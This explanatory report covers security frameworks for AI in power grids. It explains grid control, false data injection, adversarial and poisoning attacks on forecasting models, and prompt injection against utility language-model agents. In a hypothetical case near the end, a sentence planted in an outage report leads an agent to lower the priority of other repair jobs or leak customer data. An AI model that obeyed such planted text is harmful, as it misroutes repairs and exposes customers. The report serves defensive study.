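# Security frameworks for AI in electricity grids and energy systems

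## Where is AI used in a power system, and what needs protecting?

Electric utilities and grid operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, to spot equipment that is close to failing and, more recently, to answer their staff's questions in plain language. A security framework for such AI is an agreed set of risk categories, required safeguards, tests and evidence. Companies use it to identify what could go wrong with a system and to show others that they have dealt with the problem. The subject also covers AI that attackers use against the grid. It differs from computer security in a bank largely because of the physics of electricity.

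### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, shows whether supply and demand are balanced. It is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from NERC, the body that writes and enforces North American grid reliability standards, compares each interconnection (a region whose generators all turn in step) to one large machine. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when a power station drops out.

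When a large generator fails, the heavy spinning parts of the remaining generators give up some of their stored energy in the first few seconds, which slows the fall in frequency. Engineers call this inertia. Within about a minute, governors, which work much like the cruise control in a car, sense the lower frequency and raise each generator's output. At a typical setting, a governor would use the generator's full capability if frequency were off by 3 hertz. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz. Software called automatic generation control does that over roughly one to ten minutes. Over the following hours, operators line up fresh reserves.

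One number steers automatic generation control. Each area responsible for its own balance calculates its area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock error, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's frequency bias, a negative number that gives the megawatts of support the area should provide its neighbours for each 0.1 hertz of deviation. In a NERC example, an area has bought 300 megawatts but 310 are flowing in, B is −50 and frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so ACE is −5, which means the area should generate 5 megawatts more even though frequency is slightly high. This loop uses no machine learning, but its measurements feed almost directly into generator control. A false reading from one boundary meter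 would make ACE show a shortfall that does not exist, and generators would respond to it.

Operators must also be ready for the next breakdown. Under the N-1 criterion, they run the system so that losing its single most important generator or line would not push the remaining equipment past its limits. Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints a chapter of the official inquiry into the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, explains that each loss changes which further losses would be dangerous. NERC's policy at the time of the blackout gave operators no more than 30 minutes to identify the new worst case and return the system to a state that could survive it.

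Failures spread because power divides among all available paths, and operators can't send it down a chosen line. When one line trips (disconnects itself), its neighbours take up the flow and heat up. The hot metal stretches and the lines sag, and a line that sags into a tree short-circuits and trips as well. Low voltage can also spread failures, because automatic relays disconnect customers or generators to prevent damage if the voltage drops too far.

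In the recent example, voltage was too high rather than too low. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the findings of an expert panel that reported in March 2026. Oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain combined to drive voltage up, which disconnected still more generators. The panel's list of causes includes no attack or AI system. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that nearly 60 million people lost electricity and that the last supplies returned after about 17 hours. Ninety seconds is hardly enough time for an operator to read a recommendation, let alone question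 it, so an AI tool that only advises has to be useful earlier, by helping operators avoid a fragile state.

### The control room and its computers

Operators watch the grid through SCADA, which collects readings from remote equipment and sends it commands. Most SCADA systems poll each data point every two to six seconds. The readings feed the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software operators use to monitor and run a transmission grid. The EMS estimates the grid's most likely condition from many imperfect measurements (state estimation), identifies single components whose loss would cause trouble, and runs automatic generation control.

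All of this is operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Unlike a failure in office IT, which can lose a company money or expose its secrets, a wrong command in OT can open a circuit breaker.

Engineers commonly sort OT and IT with the Purdue model, which has levels running from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, uses these levels to show where AI is used.

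| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA places there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as meters and breakers in a substation | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, plant control systems, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
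| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past readings, site-wide support systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection across OT and IT data |

The model suits a factory better than a grid. An EMS fits level 3 most closely because it supervises substations, but those substations are spread over a whole state, not on one site. The model is still useful because it shows how far each AI use is from the equipment, which is a fair first guess at how much harm an error could do.

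### Forecasts, language models and agents

CISA finds mostly predictive models on levels 0 to 3. These learn from past measurements to produce a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand or whether a transformer looks abnormal. On levels 4 and 5 it finds large language models, which generate text in answer to a request, sometimes using data that staff have exported from the OT network. These models usually include some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. AI agents also take actions through software tools, which brings further risks that a later section covers.

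Whether a system advises operators or controls equipment is a separate question. The grid has long used automatic control. Governors act without a person, as do the relays that disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls too low. Engineers set the rules for these devices in advance, so they can state what a relay will do at a given frequency. Nobody can predict as confidently what a trained model will do in conditions absent from its training data.

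An AI model that only gives advice can also end up controlling equipment through other software. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electric load, found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data to the program that dispatches generators. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. If a model's forecast becomes one of those inputs, its mistakes will change how generators are dispatched, even though nobody gave the model control over them.

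### What is in routine use, and what is still a trial

Forecasting is the oldest and best-established use of AI in power systems. Researchers were already trying neural networks on demand forecasts in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (2024), a research review by Chen, Fan and colleagues for the US Department of Energy. Solar and wind output also need forecasting, and batteries have added the need to forecast how much charge they will hold, which limits what they can deliver.

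ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the most specific account of real deployment. Two of ERCOT's forecasting tools were in service by August 2025. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their demand. Every hour, the tools issue forecasts for the next two hours (in five-minute steps), the next day and the next week. The main forecast averages seven conventional machine-learning models, and a neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff see the results on an internal web platform, so the tools only advise them.

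For anomaly detection, ERCOT still used fixed rules to catch the pricing errors described above while it developed a replacement that combines statistical tests with machine learning. It reported promising early results but no error rates. Language models that help operators in an emergency, or give staff quick access to maintenance records and procedures, appear in the same document only as future ideas.

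Other operators' accounts fit that order. NERC published its white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, described experiments and warned that the technology's potential would take time to realise. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, a network of system operators, mentioned custom assistants that help employees with company policies and desk procedures, while automated decision support for operators was still being scoped as research. Such assistants belong on the office levels of the ladder.

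Newer claims are bolder but have less evidence behind them. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects alongside drones and cloud computing. An official of Argonne National Laboratory told a 2026 summit, as MeriTalk reported, that a new AI model of the grid had done computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The figure is the laboratory's own, from demonstration projects, and doesn't show that the answers are right. Still, faster computation would meet a real need. ERCOT limits the range of real-time studies it runs on secure dispatch because the calculation takes so long.

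It is less clear how widely utilities use AI for predictive maintenance and local control. CISA notes that some modern controllers already run lightweight predictive models, but its table of uses mixes established applications with potential ones, so a listing doesn't prove that utilities rely on that use. On this evidence, it is fair to call forecasting routine and language-model support for operators experimental. Adoption of the uses in between probably varies by company.

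The obstacles ERCOT lists help explain the pace. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. It has hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of them are ready to build machine-learning tools. The CIP standards, the mandatory North American security rules for the high-voltage grid, also limit its use of cloud computing, where other industries do most of their heavy computation.

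### Safety, security and reliability

Power engineers distinguish between safety, security and reliability, which outsiders often treat as the same thing. CISA uses "safety" only for physical harm to people or property. A tool that recommends switching on a line while a repair crew is working on it creates a safety problem. Security concerns information and computers, specifically whether data stays confidential, accurate and available. An intruder who alters the readings from a substation has breached security even if nobody notices any effect. Reliability means that the power stays on. The Iberian blackout was a reliability failure that involved no intruder.

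The aims can conflict. A generator that disconnects when voltage rises too high protects its own equipment, but a series of such disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal. Security measures can also cause disruption, on a smaller scale. Locking an account after several failed passwords is sensible in an office but hazardous in a control room during a storm. An AI system could therefore pass a framework that assesses only security and still make the grid less reliable.

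The balance between the aims is different in other parts of the energy sector. The gas stored in a pipeline usually gives operators more time to respond than they would have with a power line, but the worst outcome is fire or explosion. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so its operators keep its protection systems separate from the ones that run it day to day. Any AI near the protection systems must satisfy a nuclear safety regulator.

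Rooftop solar, home batteries and vehicle chargers belong to huge numbers of owners. Many connect through a manufacturer's internet service, and no control room watches each one. Small solar installations contributed to the Iberian blackout, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a blog summary and so a weaker source than the report itself. It says that many inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, tripped on high voltage, and that small installations can be exposed to high voltage even when the transmission grid's own voltage is within limits. ERCOT suggests using machine learning to infer what small generators are doing from dips in substation load when prices rise, which suggests that operators lack a direct view of them.

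### What needs protecting

Both the historical data used to train a model and the live readings it works on need protecting. Pooling operational data for training makes it more valuable to an intruder, and CISA warns that an attacker could use the pooled data to plan more precise attacks on equipment. ERCOT adds that data nobody considered sensitive may need stronger security and backup once critical decisions depend on it.

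The model needs protection from tampering, but its accuracy also drifts without tampering as real conditions move away from its training data. This can happen quickly on a grid that adds batteries and solar farms every month. The software around the model includes data feeds, code libraries, vendors' updates and the web page where an operator sees a forecast. Familiar weaknesses in any of these can corrupt the result even when the model works perfectly, so access control, audit logs and encryption matter as much here as in any other system.

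The effect of an AI model's error depends on the model's permissions. A language model that can only search manuals may mislead a member of staff, but one with write access, meaning permission to change settings, records or equipment, can make the wrong change itself.

Operators' judgement also needs protecting, but it is easy to overlook because it is not a computer asset. False alarms add to operators' workload at the worst moments. Over time, operators who rely on a good tool also lose the skill of running equipment without it. Conventional or manual operation is often the fallback when someone switches the AI off, and it may not work if nobody has practised it.

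The last level is the physical process, which includes the lines, transformers and generators, and the N-1 margin that keeps one failure from causing others. Governors and protective relays already act on local measurements within seconds, without waiting for the control room. A utility that adds AI at higher levels has good reason to keep these devices independent of it, so that they still enforce limits the AI cannot change when a forecast is bad or a recommendation has been manipulated.

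## How can the data and models behind grid AI be attacked?

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced a summary report, released on 29 April, that was an early official attempt to sort the risks. The report groups them into four categories: unintentional failures of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain.

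Only adversarial attacks and supply-chain compromise involve tampering with a utility's own AI. Unintentional failures, such as drift, need no attacker, and in hostile applications the intruder uses AI, whether or not the target does. Adversarial attacks differ in the access they require. Someone who falsifies substation readings has to reach the utility's meters or the network that carries their data, while someone who corrupts a weather forecast may never touch the utility's computers. The access an attack requires is a better indicator of its likelihood than its category is.

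Language models have their own weakness, prompt injection, which works through text. Attacks on predictive and control models work through numbers.

### Falsified measurements

The attack with the longest research history, false data injection, targets state estimation, which uses no machine learning. It matters for AI because forecasting tools, anomaly detectors and recommendation systems can all rely on the estimator's output. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an intruder could distort that output without triggering the software's error check.

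The control room has a list of meter readings, z, and engineers want a shorter list of unknowns, x. In the simplified model that the 2009 paper uses, the unknowns are the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, and differences between those angles drive the flow of power. The two lists are related by

z = Hx + e

H is a matrix determined by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is ordinary meter error. Because there are more readings than unknowns, the software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the actual readings with Hx̂, the readings that x̂ implies. If the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, the software treats at least one reading as bad.

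Suppose an intruder adds a set of changes, a, to the readings. If a = Hc, where c can be any shift in the unknowns, the altered readings equal H(x + c) + e. Working meters would send exactly those readings if the grid really were in the state x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the residual the original readings had. If they passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

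In a numerical example, three identical lines connect three buses (junctions where lines and equipment connect) in a triangle, with one meter on each line. The flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends, so the flows from bus 1 to bus 2 and from bus 2 to bus 3 must add up to the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 (P12 + P23 = P13). True flows of P12 = 0.5, P23 = 0.3 and P13 = 0.8, in units of 100 megawatts, satisfy this rule.

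| Readings sent | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Best-fitting flows, in the same order | Residual on each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 | 0 |
| Only line 1–3 altered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.567, 0.933, 0.367 | about 0.067 |
| Lines 1–3 and 2–3 altered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0 |

Altering only the reading on line 1–3 breaks the rule by 0.2, and the best fit spreads that error evenly over the three meters. Suppose the meters' normal error has a standard deviation of 0.01. The check divides each residual by 0.01, squares the results and adds them, which gives about 133. With one more meter than unknowns and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 3.84, so the check raises an alarm.

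Raising the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3 together still satisfies the rule. In the notation above, c lowers the angle at bus 3 by 0.2 and leaves the other angles unchanged. The control room now has a consistent but false picture, in which bus 3 draws 1.5 instead of 1.1 and bus 2 draws nothing instead of 0.2.

The attacker needs to know H, which means knowing the current layout of the grid, and must be able to alter every reading that the chosen error c affects. On the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering only 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one unknown.

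Securing a meter forces its entry in a to be zero. If the utility secures the meter on line 2–3, the attacker can still send 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3, which obey the rule. If it secures any two of the three meters, only the true readings pass. For complete protection, the secured meters must be able to determine every unknown by themselves. A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles once one bus serves as the reference, so this would take at least 299 well-chosen meters. Securing fewer still helps because it limits the attacker's choice of c.

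The journal version of *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) added a variant that keeps the false data within the error the check tolerates. In the three-bus case, a single false reading on line 1–3 could be off by about 0.034, roughly 4% of the true flow, and still pass. Even an attacker who controls only one meter and doesn't know H can therefore introduce a small error.

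### Detectors that learn

Since the residual check has this blind spot, researchers have trained machine-learning models to recognise false data by its patterns. These detectors can catch attacks that the residual check misses, but attackers can target them too. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, start from an attack that already passes the residual check. A further small change, chosen to evade a learned detector, can hide the attack from that detector as well.

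Their defence replaces the single neural network with a pool of networks, which adds randomness to the boundary between normal and suspicious data. In simulations on IEEE test grids, the pool reached up to 94.2% accuracy against the disguised attacks. Accuracy passed 99% when the researchers combined the pool with a physical version of the same idea, in which operators slightly change the electrical properties of some lines so that the attacker's copy of H goes out of date.

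*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a generator of false readings that doesn't start from a copy of H. It learns how flows respond to voltage changes from existing sensors' past measurements, then alters only the channels the attacker controls. The researchers compared it with seven older attacks on the IEEE 300-bus system, using a year of hourly demand from PJM. They tested the attacks against ten learned detectors and conventional checks, and measured the damage with full nonlinear state estimation. They report a favourable balance between stealth and impact at several levels of sensor access. If that holds up, keeping the grid model secret protects less than the 2009 analysis implied, because an intruder who can read the sensors' history can learn a usable substitute.

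How much an attacker gains from fooling a detector depends partly on what the detector may do on its own. *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, an August 2026 announcement from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, lists a project called CyPhyAI. The project aims to build a system that selects responses to an attack and either recommends them or carries them out. Automatic responses are useful against fast attacks, but they also give an intruder a reason to trigger them when nothing is wrong.

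### Small changes to a forecast's inputs

An adversarial input is an input x that an attacker has altered by a small amount Δx to make the model's output f(x + Δx) as wrong as possible. The attacker keeps Δx under a limit small enough to escape notice. A forecaster that copes well with noisy data can still fail badly on adversarial inputs, because random errors tend to cancel out over a day of readings, while crafted errors all push the forecast in the same direction.

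An attacker needs to be able to change at least one of the model's inputs and to know which changes will affect its output. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate this directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sends the model queries and observes how the outputs change, or develops the attack on a substitute model.

Demand forecasts are a natural target because they depend on weather data from outside the utility. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three kinds of neural network to forecast Swiss electricity demand, using demand data from January 2015 to May 2017 and temperature forecasts for the main cities. With unaltered data, the average error was 1.5% to 1.7%. When the researchers changed the temperatures by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2.2 degrees Celsius),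 without knowing the models' parameters, the average error rose to between 9% and 13%.

In a simulated grid, a program used the false forecasts to choose the next day's generators, which then had to meet the real demand. Forecasts that were too high mostly raised costs, on some days by the equivalent of four or five hours of normal running, at about $72,000 an hour. Forecasts that were too low left too few generators on. Over ten weeks of test data, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 27% or 31% of days, depending on the attack method.

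Those percentages depend heavily on the simulated grid, which had seven generators, a reserve of 3% of forecast demand and no connections to other countries, whereas the real Swiss grid can import power. The simulated operator also could not start another power station once real demand began to exceed the forecast. The rise in forecast error is a more reliable result because it depends only on the models and the data.

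*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the group, added transmission lines with limited capacity. The generators in its 14-bus test system could supply more than one and a half times the year's peak demand, and clean forecasts never led to power cuts. An attacker who knew the network's layout and changed temperature data by up to 5 degrees Fahrenheit could cause cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. On more than 40 of those days, falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough. Spare generating capacity did not help, because the false forecast had left it switched off.

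However, forecast error is a poor guide to harm. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network forecast German day-ahead prices, and the researchers altered its inputs in two ways, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the network. One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The other tried to invert the day's price profile so that expensive hours looked cheap.

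The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times larger, but the second cost the factories more. A production schedule depends on which hours are cheaper than others, so a forecast that is too high all day barely changes it. A utility that checks only how far an attack moves the forecast would rank these two attacks in the wrong order. The researchers judged that changes above about a tenth of a standard deviation would be easy to spot. Below that limit, the factories kept about 90% of their savings from flexible production. At five times the limit, the most flexible factory lost all its savings.

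The weather data that grid AI uses increasingly comes from AI. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that precisely altered observations can change the extreme-weather forecasts of diffusion models, a type of generative AI used in systems such as GenCast. The alterations barely affect the observations' overall statistics. An attacker needs a way to feed false observations to a weather agency but does not need access to any energy company. Although the experiment did not test the effect on demand forecasts, it means that a utility could receive a bad weather forecast from an honest supplier over a secure connection.

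### After a blackout

Small forecast errors matter most when the grid has the least margin for error, such as during a restart after a blackout. Operators often restart a local network by forming microgrids, small sections that run on their own generation, and reconnecting customers in stages. They use a demand forecast to decide how many customers to reconnect at each stage. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated this process. They altered a few weather entries in the 72 hours of data behind the forecast, then tested the resulting plan against the true demand.

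The attack affected the four microgrids in the modified IEEE 123-bus network very differently. In one, four altered entries made the plan fail at its second stage and left 81% of demand without power. Another failed with six altered entries, leaving about 22% of demand without power, and a third failed with eight, leaving only about 1% without power. The fourth restarted normally despite the attack, which the paper attributes to spare balancing capacity or to the attacked bus having little influence.

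In the worst case, which the paper examines in detail, planned demand was 2,822 kilowatts and true demand was 2,844, a gap of less than 1%. The stage failed because the inverters holding the microgrid's frequency steady could not raise their output fast enough to cover the gap. This makes the attack seem less powerful and the restart plan more fragile. Chen and colleagues' Swiss models had larger percentage errors than this on clean data, so a plan with so little slack could fail through ordinary forecast error. The study assumes that the forecast is otherwise accurate. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more of those inverters' capacity free for the later stages, which would also help against ordinary errors.

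### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A controller acts directly on equipment, while a forecast usually passes through a person or another program first. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions in a simulator and scoring the results. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tests a controller trained this way, which manages voltage on the IEEE 123-bus network through the inverters of 20 solar installations. The attacker alters the voltage measurements that reach the controller, using the controller's internal values to choose the changes.

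The researchers compared a crude attack, which computes its changes in one step, with one that refines them over several steps. The crude attack lowered the controller's average score more, but the refined attack caused substantially more voltage violations, when the voltage leaves its permitted range. As with the factories, the usual performance measure made the wrong attack look more dangerous. Scores are suitable for training a controller, but a utility has to count violations to know whether an attack could damage equipment.

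The crude attack would also be easier to catch. It changed more than 92% of the readings it altered by the maximum amount allowed, a pattern that a simple check could look for.

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked readings in the training data. The voltage study trained two controllers this way, one on each attack, and a third without adversarial training. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which adversarial training made models more robust but less accurate. A utility would accept lower accuracy every day in exchange for protection on the rare day of an attack.

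Attackers may find local networks easier to access than the transmission grid, because local voltage readings come from small devices spread over streets and rooftops rather than from guarded substations.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison a model before anyone uses it by tampering with the records it learns from. This requires temporary write access to the past data stored by the utility or its supplier, but the attacker need not be present when the model goes into service.

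*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests a method for finding corrupted records in demand forecasting data. Its test attacks raise or lower a randomly chosen share of past demand values by a percentage. Forecasts fitted to inflated records tend to overestimate demand, which can cause severe economic losses. If an attacker raises a random 20% of the records by 30%, the average record rises by 6%, and a simple regression fitted to them will forecast about 6% too high, several times the normal error of a good forecast.

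An error that large would show up within days, once real demand came in below the forecast. A careful attacker would therefore make smaller changes, or alter only records from rare conditions such as the hottest afternoons, when the utility has few records to compare and the forecast matters most. Testing before deployment may not catch this, because developers usually test on part of the same historical records, set aside from training. If the attacker altered that part too, the model's forecasts will match it and the model will pass. Records from an independent source, such as the metering data used for billing, give a better comparison.

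Attack detectors are exposed to the same problem. If the records labelled "normal" contain an intruder's activity, the detector learns to ignore it.

### Stolen and copied models

An attacker can steal a model by reading it from the server that stores it, or by querying it enough times to train an imitation on its answers. They can then use the copy to plan changes to the original model's inputs offline, with unlimited attempts and no risk of discovery. The stolen model may also reveal information about its training data, such as how a large customer uses power.

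An attacker may not need to steal a forecasting model, though. In one of their two black-box methods, Chen and colleagues trained a substitute forecaster and designed false temperatures to mislead it. These temperatures disrupted the real models' forecasts almost as much as those designed by querying the real models directly. The Swiss demand data came from ENTSO-E's public data service. The test favoured the attacker because the substitute learned from the same records as the real models, and Chen and colleagues warn that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack.

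Keeping a model secret is worthwhile, but it can't be the main defence when similar data is public. Controlling who can query the model protects it better. An attacker who uses trial queries to estimate how a forecast responds to each input needs at least two queries per input value, and must repeat them as the attack develops. A forecasting service that limits and logs queries has a fair chance of detecting the attack.

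### Compromised suppliers

Most utilities rely on outside suppliers for some of what they run. A forecasting product may include a model trained elsewhere, open-source code libraries, a cloud service and a weather subscription. An attacker who compromises any of these does not need to break into the utility, because the utility itself installs the altered update or reads the altered data. One intrusion can also reach every customer of the same supplier.

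The attack then takes one of the forms already described, but further upstream. An intruder at a model developer can poison the training data or replace the finished model, and an intruder at a weather service can alter the temperatures it supplies. Chao and colleagues point out that weather data often arrives from outside services without strong cryptographic proof of its origin. Such proof would expose tampering in transit but not at the source. The 2025 outlier-detection paper lists a 2018 incident at a load-forecasting service provider among the events that drew attention to the problem.

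Tampering is harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but a neural network is a long list of numbers, and those that produce a hidden behaviour look like all the others. Buyers therefore need to know what went into a model and who handled it, which a bill of materials is meant to record.

### From simulation to a real grid

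The experiments on forecasting, detection and control all ran on test networks or recorded data, not on working power systems. Most gave the attacker an advantage, such as access to the original training records or the model's parameters.

Liu and colleagues explain why false data injection would be harder in practice. Planned maintenance and unexpected outages often change a grid's layout, so an attacker's copy of H soon becomes wrong. The current version normally exists only in heavily guarded control centres, and many meters are in physically protected substations. People usually take part in decisions, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The simplified equations behind the 2009 derivation also become inaccurate on large grids. An intruder who can rewrite readings from ten substation meters may also have more direct ways to cause damage.

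Some of these obstacles have become weaker. The 2026 generator of false readings learns its model of the grid from measurements, and its readings still affected the full nonlinear calculation. Experienced operators are also less of an obstacle to attacks on an automated voltage controller, because nobody reviews each of its actions.

Attacks through weather data require neither knowledge of the grid's layout nor access to a substation, but they depend on nobody noticing the false data. The Swiss experiment represented stealth by capping the temperature change, and Kortmann and Cramer set their limit by judging which altered data would look wrong to a person. Neither study showed the false data to working operators or compared it with data from a second weather service. Such a comparison would cost a utility little and make it much harder to hide temperatures that are consistently several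 degrees too high or too low for a whole day.

STAISYS, another project in the Sandia National Laboratories announcement, will place AI in emulated energy systems and subject it to simulated attacks. Emulation reproduces how the control equipment and its network behave, so an attacker in the experiment has to get past more of the obstacles a real one would face. The team plans to run enough trials to estimate how much damage each route of attack does and how uncertain those estimates are.

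## What changes when utilities use language models and agents?

A language model takes in text rather than the numbers a forecasting model uses, and at a utility that text can come from customers, contractors and suppliers. If the model is part of an AI agent, the text can also lead to changes in the utility's records or equipment. These systems therefore need their own threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and with what effect.

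### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types a command into the address field of a web form, the database stores it as an address instead of running it. A language model has no equivalent separation. The program that runs the model joins the company's instructions, an employee's question and any relevant documents into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model generates a continuation. Developers can label each part, and they train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the labels are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

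In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a research survey, traces this to the blurred boundary between data and instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to bypass a model's safeguards. With prompt injection, the user can be an honest dispatcher, and the attacker does not need to log in.

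Attackers can plant such text in many places in a control centre. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), which proposes a way to check agents' commands before they take effect, lists equipment descriptions, vendors' documents, tickets and notes attached to alarms.

Because a language model's answers vary, a model that ignored a planted instruction in testing may follow it the next time. If the instruction has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The supplier may also replace the model behind a service, in which case earlier tests were run on a different model.

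### A planted sentence in an outage report

In a hypothetical example, a utility uses an agent to sort outage reports during a storm. The agent matches each report to a work order and can edit the orders, which determine where repair crews go next. The Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), based on a presentation by an executive of the equipment maker GE Vernova, reports that AI already informs grid management and field dispatch.

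1. Someone files a report through the public web form. It describes a dark street, then adds a sentence asking whatever software reads it to give the other open jobs in the district low priority.
2. The program around the model gives it the company's instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of the report.
3. On most occasions the model sorts the report and ignores the extra sentence. This time its answer includes a request to use the work-order tool to lower the priority of the other jobs.
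4. The program passes that request to the work-management system under the agent's account. The model cannot change an order by itself.
5. The work-management system checks whether the account may edit these orders. It may, so the system makes the change, and the log shows a valid edit by an authorised user.
6. Crews go elsewhere, and the other streets in the district wait longer for repairs.

Nobody stole a password or installed malware. The bad answer came in step 3, and write access turned it into a bad action in step 5. With the same model and the same planted sentence, different permissions produce very different results:

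| What the agent's account may do | What the planted sentence can cause |
|---|---|
| Read reports and write summaries | A misleading summary, which a dispatcher can compare with the report |
| Draft changes for a person to approve | A bad draft, which takes effect only if the person approves it |
| Edit only the order that the report concerns | One job with the wrong priority |
| Edit any order | The wrong repair queue for a whole district |

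The same agent could also leak information. Work orders may contain customers' addresses, notes about who depends on medical equipment, and gate codes for substations. If the agent can text a reply to whoever filed a report, an attacker could plant a sentence telling it to include those details. For the leak to happen, the agent must be able to read private data, take in untrusted text, and have a channel to the outside, so removing any one of these prevents it. Outside channels are easy to overlook, since an agent that can't send messages still has one if it updates a ticket that a contractor can see.

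However, closing the outside channel would not have protected the repair queue, because that attack needed only untrusted text and write access. This utility cannot remove the untrusted text, since the agent's job is to read reports from the public, so it has to limit what the agent can see, change and send.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published success rates for prompt injection range from under 1% to 99%, largely because some tests allow the attacker one try and others allow hundreds. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared single and repeated attempts on the same 1,024 tasks with seven web agents. Fixed injections, sent once, succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

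When the goal required a change in an application, such as an edited record, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, compared with 41% and 81% when the goal affected only the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for utilities, but 8% is still a high failure rate for an agent that can edit any work order.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. These rates are lower than the adaptive results partly because they count single attempts, while *BrowseSafe++* counted a task as lost if any attempt succeeded.

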